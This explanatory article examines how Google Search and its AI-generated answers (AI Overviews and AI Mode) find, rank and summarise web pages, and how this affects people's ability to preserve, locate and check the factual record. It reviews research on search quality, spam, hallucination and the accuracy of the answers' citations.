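# Search engines, AI-generated answers and public access to factual records

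## What is the factual record, and how do people reach it through search?

The factual record is the body of documents, news reports, data and archives from which people can establish what happened. Most people now reach it through a search engine, which takes a few typed words and returns a ranked list of links to web pages. Since 2024 Google, by far the most widely used search engine, has also placed an AI-generated answer above those links for many searches. Critics fear that such answers are sometimes false or hard to check, and that they draw readers away from the sites and archives that hold the record. Google replies that people ask more questions than before and find more of the web.

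Suppose a woman in a small town wants to know why the public swimming pool closed in 2014. The local newspaper reported the council's vote, a court ruled on a complaint from the swimming club, and a government table lists what the town spent on leisure each year. The county archive has a letter in which an engineer warned the mayor about the roof. All four documents are part of the factual record, but none settles the question alone. The reporter may have miscounted the vote, and the engineer may have been wrong about the roof. The record contains many mistakes, but it is still useful because people can find them by comparing documents.

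The factual record can serve the public in this way only if someone has preserved it and people can find it and check it against its source.

Preservation used to depend mostly on paper and libraries. A web page lasts only as long as someone pays to keep it online. If the newspaper closes, or rebuilds its site and changes the old addresses, links to the report on the vote stop working. This gradual loss of working links is called link rot. Web archives save dated copies of some of the pages that disappear, but some publishers now block archives from copying their pages. The largest public web archive is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

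A document can survive and still be out of reach. If no catalogue describes the box that holds the engineer's letter, the woman will never learn that he wrote it. A web page is also out of reach if no search engine lists it, or if it appears so far down the results that nobody scrolls to it.

Checking a claim means tracing it back to the evidence for it. Someone who reads that the pool closed because of an unsafe roof should be able to find the engineer's letter, see who wrote it and when, and see whether the engineer recommended a repair. A claim can be easy to find but impossible to check, for instance when dozens of websites repeat it and none names the letter.

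### From web page to result list

When someone types a query, a search engine searches material it collected earlier, not the live web. In its guide for website owners, Google divides the work into three stages (crawling, indexing and serving results), and a page can drop out at any of them.

Google collects web pages by crawling. No central register of pages exists, so Google has to discover them, mainly by following links from pages it already knows and by reading lists that site owners submit. A program called Googlebot, a crawler, then visits the addresses and downloads text, images and videos. An algorithm determines which sites it visits, how often, and how many pages it takes from each. Googlebot also runs the code on a page as a browser would, because many sites use code to load text that the crawler would otherwise miss. A site owner can turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt,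 and a page behind a login may also be inaccessible.

In the indexing stage, Google analyses what its crawler fetched and stores the result in its index, a database spread over thousands of computers. On a page for the general public, Google compares the index to a library and says it holds hundreds of billions of web pages and other items. The comparison is fair for size but less so for permanence, because a library keeps a book after its publisher has gone out of business, while a search engine sooner or later drops a page that has gone offline. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index any page, and low quality is one of the common reasons it gives for leaving a page out. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. If forty sites carry the same agency report about the pool, the reader will usually see only one of them, which may not be the one that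 published first.

When a query arrives, Google searches its index for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops therefore returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank, though it sells advertisements that appear on the same page. It does not publish the full set of factors or their weights. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the workings of the ranking "by design, inscrutable to end users" in WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?* Site owners still study the ranking, and specialists in the search engine optimisation (SEO) trade design pages to rank higher.

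The reader then had a list of results, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text. She had to choose a source, and choosing between the local newspaper, the council's website and an anonymous forum already required some knowledge of who tends to be reliable. She had to open the page, find the relevant passage and judge it by asking who wrote the page, when, on what evidence, and whether another page on the list gave a different account. A hurried reader could skip these steps and take the first result on trust. But the sources appeared next to each other under their own names, so readers could notice when they disagreed.

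### Language models and AI answers

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, such as books and websites, to produce likely continuations of text. During training, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, then adjusts billions of internal numbers to make its next prediction slightly better. It learns, for example, that "The council voted to close the" is more likely to be followed by "pool" or "school" than by "Tuesday". Developers then train it further to respond to questions and instructions. It writes an answer one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. What the model learns in training is stored in its internal numbers, not as documents with authors and dates. It can therefore state correctly how a court ruled without having a copy of the ruling, and it can describe a ruling that no court ever made just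 as fluently.

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search, usually with links. In search products, the search engine generally retrieves pages on the question and the model writes from them. Google has two such products. An AI Overview is a short answer that Google places above the result list without the user requesting it. AI Mode is a conversational search in which the answer is the main content of the page and the user can ask further questions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot compete with both. The woman who asks about the pool may now read, in two sentences, that the council closed it after an engineer found the roof unsafe. Software has chosen the sources and drawn a conclusion from them, but she can still take the time to follow the links and do that work herself.

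### How Google's search page changed

In May 2023 Google offered AI answers to people who signed up for an experiment called the Search Generative Experience, and in March 2024 it began testing them on some users who had not signed up, according to Search Engine Land. On 14 May 2024 it began rolling them out to everyone in the United States under the name AI Overviews. Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid (2024), wrote in *Generative AI in Search: Let Google do the searching for you* that she expected them to reach more than a billion people by the end of 2024.

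AI Mode followed on 5 March 2025, as a test for paying subscribers, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising. Google opened it to all adults in the United States on 20 May, and by October it was available in more than 200 countries and territories.

The two products then began to merge. From January 2026, a person reading an AI Overview on a phone could type a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode with the context kept, according to Google's *Just ask anything*. 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) reports that tapping "Show more" to read the rest of an Overview also led to AI Mode. On 19 May 2026, Google extended follow-up questions to desktop computers and introduced a new search box, which Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes as the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. The box expands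 to fit longer questions, suggests ways to word them, and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs. Reid said that the company wanted to remove the "friction" between the summaries and AI Mode, according to TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years*. Ordinary results remained available. At the same event, Google announced "information agents" for subscribers, which watch the web for news on a chosen question and send a written update, so the subscriber need not open a search page.

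On 12 November 2026 Google made a new language model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode. It also uses the model for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) reports that Search is now better at handling typing errors and questions with several requests, and that it replies with more images, comparison tables and interactive tools instead of long blocks of text.

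These products reach a large share of people online. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. Both figures are Google's own, and they measure somewhat different things. AI Overviews appear without being requested, so the first figure is closer to a count of people who were shown one than of people who wanted one. Until January 2026, people had to choose to open AI Mode, but the second figure may now include people who only tapped "Show more". Google also reported that month that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch.

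### The worry and the reply

Writers describe AI Overviews very differently depending on their profession. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026) summarises a study of more than 600 English-language articles published over one year. Google presented the answers as a seamless improvement, technology journalists raised concerns about misinformation and opacity, and SEO specialists warned that websites were losing visibility. All three largely left out the experience of ordinary users.

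Critics object to the effect of AI answers on how records are preserved, found and checked. A reader who stops at the AI answer doesn't see the source, so she can't notice that the software misread it or that the page was a joke. *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image* (Sims, 2026) cites research from April 2026 in which Google's Gemini 3 model was accurate most of the time but still produced tens of millions of false statements a day. It also becomes harder to tell where a statement came from. Roberts expects AI to make an already complex system even harder to understand, and the technology analyst Carolina Milanesi expects people to have less control over which answer they take. News organisations and many other sites also depend financially on visitors from Google, and critics use the name "Google Zero" for the point at which AI queries have killed off web search and the traffic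 it brings. A newspaper without readers stops sending reporters to the council meeting, and when it closes, its old reports may go offline with its website. The next AI answer about the pool then has fewer sources to draw on, and fewer people can tell that it is wrong. Much of the damage would go unnoticed because the documents that would reveal it would be gone.

Google's case begins with people whom the result list served badly, because keyword search favours those who already know the right words. The woman in the small town may not know that an engineer ever looked at the roof, but she can ask AI Mode why the pool closed and whether anyone had warned the council, in her own language and with spelling mistakes. People do seem to ask differently. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports Pichai's October 2026 figure that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional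 searches, and Reid told WNYC that users are now "asking the question that they really have". They also ask more often. Pichai credits AI for the fastest growth in search queries in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Reid wrote in 2024 that people with AI Overviews visit a greater diversity of websites for complex questions, and that a link inside an Overview gets more clicks than the same page would as an ordinary result. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for search, makes a similar argument for the November 2026 model in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026). He says the software splits a question into several searches and runs them at the same time, which leads people to sites they might not have discovered otherwise. Google has also kept changing how it presents those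 links. In October 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in both AI Overviews and AI Mode.

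## Have ordinary search results become worse?

People complained about Google's results long before AI answers appeared. *Three's a Trend* (Dash, 2011) gathered posts by bloggers who found the first page full of sites that sold nothing and existed mainly to show advertisements. Similar complaints spread again in the early 2020s. They are hard to test because nobody can compare this year's results with last year's unless they saved last year's at the time. German researchers saved and compared results for about a year, shortly before Google introduced AI answers to the general public.

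### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked search results for 7,392 queries that each asked for the best product of some kind, from headphones to anvils. They saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this in August 2022, and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on a collection of 200 million popular web pages using ChatNoir, a simple research search engine that matches words.

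A program can't easily tell whether a reviewer handled the product, so the researchers measured features that tend to go with poor reviews. Their main measure was affiliate links, which send the reader to a shop and earn the page's owner a commission. They also recorded each text's length, readability, number of headings and variety of vocabulary (the number of different words divided by the total). Two researchers then sorted the most frequent sites by hand. They called a site spam if it offered product lists with no genuine editorial content, and a review farm if it produced low-effort reviews in bulk with some editorial content around them. Working separately, they agreed on about three quarters of the sites.

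Of the pages Google returned, 29% had at least one affiliate link, compared with 42% on Bing and 41% on DuckDuckGo. The share was 18% on ChatNoir and 2.35% in the whole collection of web pages. The 2.35% figure exaggerates the contrast because most pages in the collection aren't reviews. ChatNoir is the fairer comparison, but it also found fewer reviews than Google, which may explain part of the gap.

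Pages near the top of the search results had more affiliate links on average than pages further down. They were also longer, easier to read, more repetitive and more broken up by headings. The correlation between a page's position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, where −1 would mean that the average fell in a perfectly straight line from the first result to the twentieth. But each average covers thousands of pages, and individual pages varied so much that the researchers could not predict a page's rank from its affiliate links. The evidence that top pages were more repetitive is weaker, because they were also longer, and longer texts naturally repeat more words.

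Spam sites made up 9% of the sites that appeared most often in Google's results, 23% in Bing's and 31% in DuckDuckGo's. The researchers considered only one of Google's 45 most frequent sites an authentic review site.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. After two of them, in August and September 2022, several spam sites vanished and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped sharply. Updates in February and April 2023 brought smaller drops. Between updates, the affiliate pages slowly rose in the rankings again. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that neither the search engines nor the spammers had gained a lasting advantage, but also that Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" over the period in terms of affiliate spam. Bing improved more, but its results were worse to begin with. Vocabulary became less varied on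 all three engines, which may mean that the quality of the writing declined while link spam decreased.

The headlines did not mention the improvement. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* also repeated a claim from the study's abstract that the majority of all search results use affiliate marketing, but the study's own counts were 29% to 42%. The study's introduction limits the claim to high-ranking product reviews. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Study Google Search Is Getting Worse*, the search journalist Barry Schwartz wondered whether he had misread the study, because he thought it reported that Google had improved. The study's measurements begin in 2022, so neither reading shows how Google compares with ten years earlier.

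### Why spam comes back

A search engine cannot directly measure how useful a page is, so it relies on signs of usefulness that a computer can read, such as the words on the page and the links that point to it. The page's owner earns money from advertisements when people visit and from commissions when they buy. A higher position in the results brings more visitors whether or not the text is any good. Once owners work out which signs count, they can earn money by producing those signs without making the page useful.

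Google's early ranking treated a link from one site to another as a recommendation, so people began to sell links and build networks of sites that linked to each other. According to *The enshittification of online search* (2025), Google responded in 2012 with an update called Penguin that devalued such links, a year after its Panda update lowered the ranking of sites with thin content.

Between May and November 2023, Google raised the rank of posts by ordinary users, on the theory that someone who has fixed a car may be a better source on mufflers than a professional website. Spammers again adapted, putting their links on sites that the new ranking favored, including Reddit, LinkedIn and Google Docs, according to the SEO specialist Lily Ray, quoted in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen in my 14-year* (Confino, 2024). Others, whom Ray calls "SEO parasites", rent space on well-known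 publishers' sites and fill it with affiliate links to benefit from the publishers' reputations. Bevendorff and colleagues found domains that someone had probably bought or hijacked for a similar purpose, and review sites that looked legitimate until they suddenly filled up with product listings copied from Amazon.

Spammers have an easier task than Google. A spam site costs little, and it can pay for itself in a few weeks at the top of the results and then disappear. Google has to demote spam without demoting honest sites, which also use SEO. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% or more of web pages are optimised to some degree. Language models make spam even cheaper to produce. Google's dominance may also help spammers, as one of the bloggers Dash quoted argued, because someone who has learned to fool one search engine can reach nearly everybody.

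Results can therefore get worse even if Google's ranking does not. The SEO consultant Philipp Götza makes this argument in Search Engine Land's *Is Google really getting worse*, citing Google's figure that it detects 40 billion spam pages a day. He remembers searching for a washing machine in 2013 and finding a page of affiliate links from people who had never tested one, and he doubts that search was ever much better.

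### Beyond product reviews

The company objected that the German study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of other searches Google handles. A spokesperson told Confino that outside measurements of other kinds of queries had found Google well ahead of its competitors. The first point is fair, and it matters for factual records because websites don't earn commissions by linking to council minutes. A question about why a swimming pool closed should therefore attract less spam than a search for headphones, though it may still attract some, because websites can earn advertising money from visits on any subject.

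Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether search results on contested facts have become worse, in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, often in posts urging others to look something up, such as whether vaccines cause autism. They ran the queries on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and gave each website in the results a quality score from earlier research. Only about a third of the pages returned for a query still appeared in its results five months later. The average quality score of the sites hardly changed, going from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale where 1 is best.

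This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in 2024, at least for sources on disputed subjects. However, the scores rate whole websites, so a careless article in a good newspaper counts as good, and a county archive's page may have no score. An average can also hide a small share of bad result pages. Robertson and colleagues used a model trained to detect data voids, which are searches for which few reliable pages exist, and classed between 0.44% and 1.16% of the result pages as data voids. For one query about a supposed plot behind the COVID lockdowns, the top result was the same conspiracy article every time.

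*The enshittification of online search*, published in December 2025, uses data on programming searches from October 2023. Its test assumes that Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, gives the best advice. Across 1,467 queries, Stack Overflow came first in 61.2% of Bing's result lists and 19.4% of Google's. This suggests that Google can do worse than a competitor in some fields, but data from a single point in time can't show a decline. According to the paper, hardly anyone has measured search quality over time, and the last large general study used data from 2011.

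None of these studies specifically tracks news, official or historical queries, and none includes systematically collected results from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore still unclear whether the result list has become worse for the searches that matter most to the factual record.

The question may also be getting harder to answer. Companies called rank trackers send automated queries to Google to record which sites appear where. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served suspected trackers altered result pages, which replace the tracked sites with social media and forum sites. One tracker said 8% of its pages were altered, and the SEO company Ahrefs estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Researchers who collect results automatically may now record pages that no ordinary user saw.

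### Commercial pressure inside Google

Some critics think Google let its search results get worse because it made money that way. They have drawn on documents from the US Department of Justice's antitrust case against the company. According to Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse*, the department argued that Google benefits when people take longer to find what they want, because it can show advertisements with each new query.

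The best-known version of the argument is *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, an April 2024 essay by the technology writer Edward Zitron. It begins with a "code yellow", Google's term for an internal emergency, which two executives declared on 5 February 2019 because search revenue was falling short. Their email, Fisher and Dischler's *Search revenue code yellow* (2019), is public as a trial exhibit. It attributes the shortfall to too few queries, late launches of products that bring in revenue, and weak demand from some advertisers. The executives asked the search and Chrome teams to find out urgently why queries were lagging, but did not ask anyone to make results worse. They also wrote that they normally pride themselves on not asking teams to worry about revenue.

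Zitron quotes Ben Gomes, then head of search, as writing that search was "getting too close to the money". In a later draft email, Gomes wrote that Google could easily increase the number of queries in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction, and that this made him deeply uncomfortable. In 2020 Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run advertising, took over search.

Zitron's main claim about the results themselves is that Google undid its own quality controls in a March 2019 ranking update to end the code yellow, though he writes that he is guessing. He infers this because website owners noticed traffic returning to sites that earlier updates had pushed down.

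Google called this "baseless speculation" in a statement published in Search Engine Roundtable's *How Man Killed Google Search Report*. It said that the update was meant to improve quality and that its advertising systems don't affect the ordinary results. It also pointed to testimony from the trial, where Gomes had said that Google would never turn off spelling correction, for example, and that some changes that are good for users reduce the number of queries. Jerry Dischler, one of the executives behind the code yellow, testified that the team responsible for ordinary results takes no data from the advertising team. Zitron replied that if an update sends traffic back to sites Google had suppressed, it is a rollback whatever Google calls it. That doesn't follow, because an update can also correct earlier mistakes, and traffic figures alone don't show whether it did that or let spam back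 in.

The emails show pressure on the search team to produce growth, but not that anyone changed the ranking for money. Google can also make a results page worse without changing the ranking. In another 2019 email, reported by Search Engine Journal, Dischler wrote that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". It was due by the end of May. That month, according to Zitron, Google replaced the bright green label on mobile advertisements with a small black one, which made the advertisements look more like ordinary results. This may well be the layout Dischler meant, and Google's assurance about ordinary results does not cover it.

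Götza describes an internal test from 2020 in which Google deliberately lowered the quality of its results for three months. By his account, the loss was equivalent to twice the information in Wikipedia, and revenue barely fell. He doubts that Google could do this for long, since users might take more than three months to leave. Others see the continued use of Google as a sign that it still works well. Rand Fishkin, an SEO expert whom Götza quotes, notes that people search as often as ever and that Google's market share has never been stronger. But people may stay with a search engine because it came with their phone. In an opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounted its earlier finding that Google illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements.

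### Lost tools for older material

For years, many Google results included a link to a cached copy of the page, saved when Google's crawler last fetched it. Google removed these links in late January 2024 and said it would soon end the cache function, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search officially retires cache link*. Danny Sullivan, a Google spokesman on search, said the feature dated from a time when pages often failed to load and that "things have greatly improved", as ZDNET's *Google Search retires one of its oldest features* reports.

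Sullivan's explanation covers the cache's original purpose, but people had found other uses for it. The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *Google Search's cache links are officially being retired*, called it an enormously helpful tool for gathering news. If a council quietly rewrote its statement about the pool, a reporter could open the cached copy and compare it with the new version. She had to be quick, because the cache was never an archive and the crawler could replace the copy on its next visit.

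In September 2024 Google began linking to the Wayback Machine instead. The Wayback Machine may hold several older versions of a page, where the cache held only one, but the link is harder to find. Users have to click the three dots beside a result, choose "More About This Page" in the panel that opens, and look for the link there (NISO, *Archived Webpages Directly Accessible Via Google Search*, 2024).

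Google also used to place a banner above some results warning that they might not include reliable information on the topic. Robertson and colleagues stopped seeing it in August 2024, although many of the searches that had triggered it still led to poor sites. The loss was small in practice, because only 301 of their 1.4 million queries had produced the banner in October 2023, and it appeared and disappeared within hours for the same query.

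Some of the remaining tools can be misused to hide published information. Google's Refresh Outdated Content form is meant to keep search results up to date. Somebody used it over about seven weeks to get news articles about a San Francisco technology executive removed from search, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole*. The attacker targeted the foundation's article nine times and two articles by the journalist Jack Poulson 21 times. Google confirmed the abuse and introduced a fix after the foundation contacted it.

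## How does a search engine write an answer, and where can errors enter?

A language model writes the AI answer from pages that the search engine has ranked. Spam or jokes near the top of the results can therefore end up in the answer and reach readers who never scroll down to the results. The model can also add mistakes of its own.

Computer scientists call this method retrieval-augmented generation. Google also calls it grounding in its guide to AI features for website owners. The software retrieves documents on the question and adds text from them to the model's input. That text then affects each word the model generates. If a retrieved report gives 3 June as the date of a council vote, "3 June" becomes much more likely to come next than any other date. The method also lets a model answer questions about events after its training, and it gives the reader pages to check.

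Google most recently described its system in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a November 2026 page for website owners. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the part of that page describing how web pages get into an answer. Together, the page and Google's earlier documents give a fairly detailed picture of the process, though only as the company describes it.

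### From the question to the links

Google's software first determines whether to show an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), one should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and the system has high confidence in its quality. For this reason, Overviews "often don't trigger", according to Google's *AI features and your website*. Google also tries not to show them for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. AI Mode answers far more questions, but it too can return links without an answer when confidence is low.

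The software can go wrong here by answering when no good page exists. Suppose the local newspaper's old reports have gone offline and the engineer's letter exists only on paper. The only page about the pool may then be one forum thread. A list of results would show the woman how little there was, but an AI answer written from that thread may look as complete as any other.

Next, the software takes the ranked results for the query and checks that they are relevant. A page can contribute only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show an extract from it, and the site's owner has not opted out of AI features. The best source may therefore be missing. The ranking can also put a joke or a careless forum post near the top, because a joke may match the words of an unusual question better than any serious page.

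An out-of-date page can cause an error in an answer even if the page was correct when published, as with a 2013 report that the pool would stay open. Google advises owners to update their pages when information changes. This makes sense for a shop's opening hours, but less so for a newspaper archive, where an old report should stay as the paper published it.

The answers depend on the ranking, so a change to the ranking can change them. In November 2026 Google switched to a new language model in Search a couple of days after it began a major ranking update. Schwartz objected that two closely connected systems probably shouldn't change at the same time. The overlap makes it hard for outsiders to tell which change altered an answer.

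The model may also write further searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google's examples are "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". In AI Mode the software can also draw on other sources, such as the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. For the woman's question, a further search about roof inspections might find the engineer's warning.

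But more searches bring in more pages, which may be about different people or places. A search for a councillor's name may return one page about him and another about a builder with the same name who went to prison. If neither page mentions the other man, the model may write that the councillor has a criminal record. This kind of error has reached the German courts. The model could mix up details about two towns' swimming pools in the same way.

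For AI Overviews, Google gives the model snippets from the pages it found. A snippet can leave out a sentence that changes the meaning of the rest. Suppose an engineer's letter says that a roof is unsafe, then says in the next paragraph that a cheap repair would fix it. If the model receives only the first paragraph, its answer will misrepresent the letter even though it matches the snippet. The model can also drop a caveat while writing, because a short answer has to leave most things out.

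The model then writes the answer, which can misrepresent its sources. If a newspaper reports that the swimming club accused the mayor of ignoring a warning, the answer may present the accusation as fact. Google tries to reduce such errors in AI Mode by rewarding the model in training for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its sources support. In 2025, Google warned that AI Mode could still misinterpret pages, miss context or treat two unlike things as equivalent. It also warned that the wording of a question could change the answer, for example if one person asks why an iguana is a good pet and another asks why it isn't. Similarly, asking why the council ignored the engineer may produce a different account from asking whether it did.

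Google next matches the answer to web pages. According to its November 2026 description, the model writes from the pages it found and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information". Google calls this citing and linking corroboration. It has also said that its models find more supporting pages while producing a response. Unlike a historian's footnote, which normally names the document she used, a link in an AI answer may lead to a page that the software judged to agree with the sentence. If the match is poor, the page may cover the same subject without supporting the statement.

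The November page also describes checks that Google makes before it shows an answer. In 2025 these included filters for explicit and harmful material, defences against spam, and a higher standard for sources on what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" questions, where bad information could do serious damage. Such filters are better suited to catching obscene text than wrong dates, because a wrong date looks just like a right one. Google also tells website owners what to do if an answer misattributes their content.

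Finally, Google chooses which links to show and where, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a variety of sources. Some links appear as icons beside a sentence, and others appear in groups or in an expandable row, so the page that supports a given sentence may be hard to find. Google has tried to make the links easier to judge. Its *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* shows a pop-up preview that identifies a passport page as the U.S. State Department's before the reader opens it.

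A reader who follows the links can catch many of these errors, but each looks different on the page:

| Error | Where it enters | What the reader finds behind the link |
|---|---|---|
| No good page exists | Decision to answer | A weak page, perhaps the only one on the subject |
| A joke or careless forum post becomes a fact | Retrieval | The original post, where the tone may be obvious |
| The source is out of date | Retrieval | A page that agrees with the answer but has an old date, or none |
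| Two people with one name become one | Related searches and writing | Pages about different people |
| A caveat disappears | Snippets and writing | The caveat, if she reads far enough |
| The model misreads a page | Writing | A text that contradicts the answer or claims less |
| The link does not back the sentence | Matching | Nothing on the point, though the statement may still be true |

### Rocks and glue

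In May 2024, soon after Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, people shared screenshots in which Google appeared to recommend eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Google (2024) confirmed that some of the strange answers were real and explained what had caused them.

Almost nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious pages discussed it. This was a data void, so the best choice would have been to show no Overview, but Google showed one after its search found a satirical text that a geological software provider had republished on its website. The provider's subject may have made the page look like a reliable source on rocks, though Google didn't say whether that played a part.

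The later steps worked more or less as designed. The model based its answer on the page, and the Overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question". The linked page supported the claim about eating rocks, but the claim was still absurd. Checking an answer against its source doesn't catch this kind of error if the software can't detect that the source is a joke.

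The pizza answer had a different cause. Many people write seriously about pizza, so Google could have used better pages. Google said that some Overviews had featured sarcastic or "troll-y" content from discussion forums, and gave the glue advice as an example of what forums can lead to. A model that receives one comment as a snippet has much less context for recognizing the tone, which a person reading the thread would probably notice.

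Google argued that these failures were mostly limited to uncommon searches, some apparently made up to produce errors. It also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including ones with dangerous answers about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. This reasonably counters the idea that ordinary users were constantly getting such advice. But people noticed these errors because they were ridiculous, and a false but plausible reason for a swimming pool's closure would not have spread on social media. Google also reported that answers had violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene and similar content, so it doesn't measure how many answers were false.

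Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and humour as sources, and restricted the use of user-written material, such as forum posts, where it might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. All the changes it listed affect either the decision to answer or the choice of sources. For the few cases where the model had misread a page, Google said only that it had improved its algorithms or removed answers that broke its policies.

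These changes have drawbacks. Forum posts contain a lot of first-hand knowledge, and a former lifeguard's post may be the only public account of the pool's last week. If Google shows no Overview, the reader still gets the same poor pages in the result list, though there she can see where each claim comes from. Google later extended its protections against satire to AI Mode, but warned that unusual searches might still produce odd answers.

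### Why retrieval does not end invention

When a language model produces a false statement that its sources don't contain, developers call it a hallucination. Google wrote in 2024 that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other products might, because it built them to show only information that top web results support. In 2025 it acknowledged that AI Mode might hallucinate in rare cases. However, Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns users that Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises them to check important information in more than one place. Google Cloud offers grounding to business customers and says one benefit is fewer hallucinations.

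Retrieval should reduce errors rather than eliminate them, because the retrieved text makes some continuations more likely but the model keeps everything it learned in training. Suppose the snippets mention the council's vote but not how many members voted for closure. News reports about votes usually give the count, so a model may add one that sounds right. Readers cannot tell this number from one taken from the newspaper. Nelson Liu, a researcher quoted by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, said it was unclear how often early AI search engines relied on the retrieved pages and how often they were "veering off" into their own content.

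Retrieval can also cause errors that a model would probably not make alone. Little of the text a model learns from suggests that rocks are edible, so a model would have been unlikely to recommend eating them without the satirical page. Google made the wrong answer more likely by adding that page to the model's input. How well retrieval works therefore depends on the quality of the pages.

A chatbot that answers without searching relies only on its training. Its answer may be correct, but it gives the reader no page to open. If the answer is that a court ruled for the council in 2015, the woman has to search for the ruling herself. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the ruling is missing from the web or never existed.

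Many chatbots can now search the web too, but searching takes time and money, so the same product may search for one answer and give sources, then give the next without either. PPC Land describes an earlier Google tool for developers that scored each request from 0 to 1 for how much it would benefit from fresh web data, then compared the score with a threshold, normally 0.3. A question about the price of a cryptocurrency scored high, and one about the chemical formula of water scored low. In newer Gemini models, the model itself determines when to search. Such a system could fail on questions about obscure past events. For example, a question about the closure of a small-town pool in 2014 may not seem to need fresh data, but the event is too obscure for a model to have learned about it reliably in training.

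## How often are AI answers wrong or unsupported?

An AI answer can be false, cite links that don't support it, or both. In December 2025, an AI Overview named the boxer Jake Paul as the winner of a fight against Anthony Joshua that was still hours away. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the answer's links did support this false claim. It led to a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, which said that Paul had won.

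An Overview may also give the right date for the council's vote on the swimming pool but link to a page about swimming lessons. The woman then has a true answer that she can't confirm from the linked page.

To test whether AI answers are true, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, which mostly limits them to questions with short, agreed answers. They can check whether the linked pages support an answer for almost any search, but this doesn't show whether the pages are right.

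### Questions with known answers

The best-known test of accuracy comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that examined Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. The newspaper's article, republished by The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

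The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test for language models. Each has one short answer that should not change over time. One was when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and the Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported it the next day. The Overview linked instead to a Facebook post without the opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

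*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the company tested Google's AI Overviews. A program typed each SimpleQA question into Google as a person would, took a screenshot of the Overview and collected the passages that its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the Overview with SimpleQA's answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then judged whether the passages supported each claim. An Overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it got something else wrong. It counted as fully supported only if the passages backed every claim, including side remarks.

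The Times reported that links did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. According to Webb's account, these are percentages of all answers, not just correct ones. As shares of correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. Webb's account also says that the comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could collect usable Overviews and links in both rounds. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a rise, but questions selected this way may not be typical.

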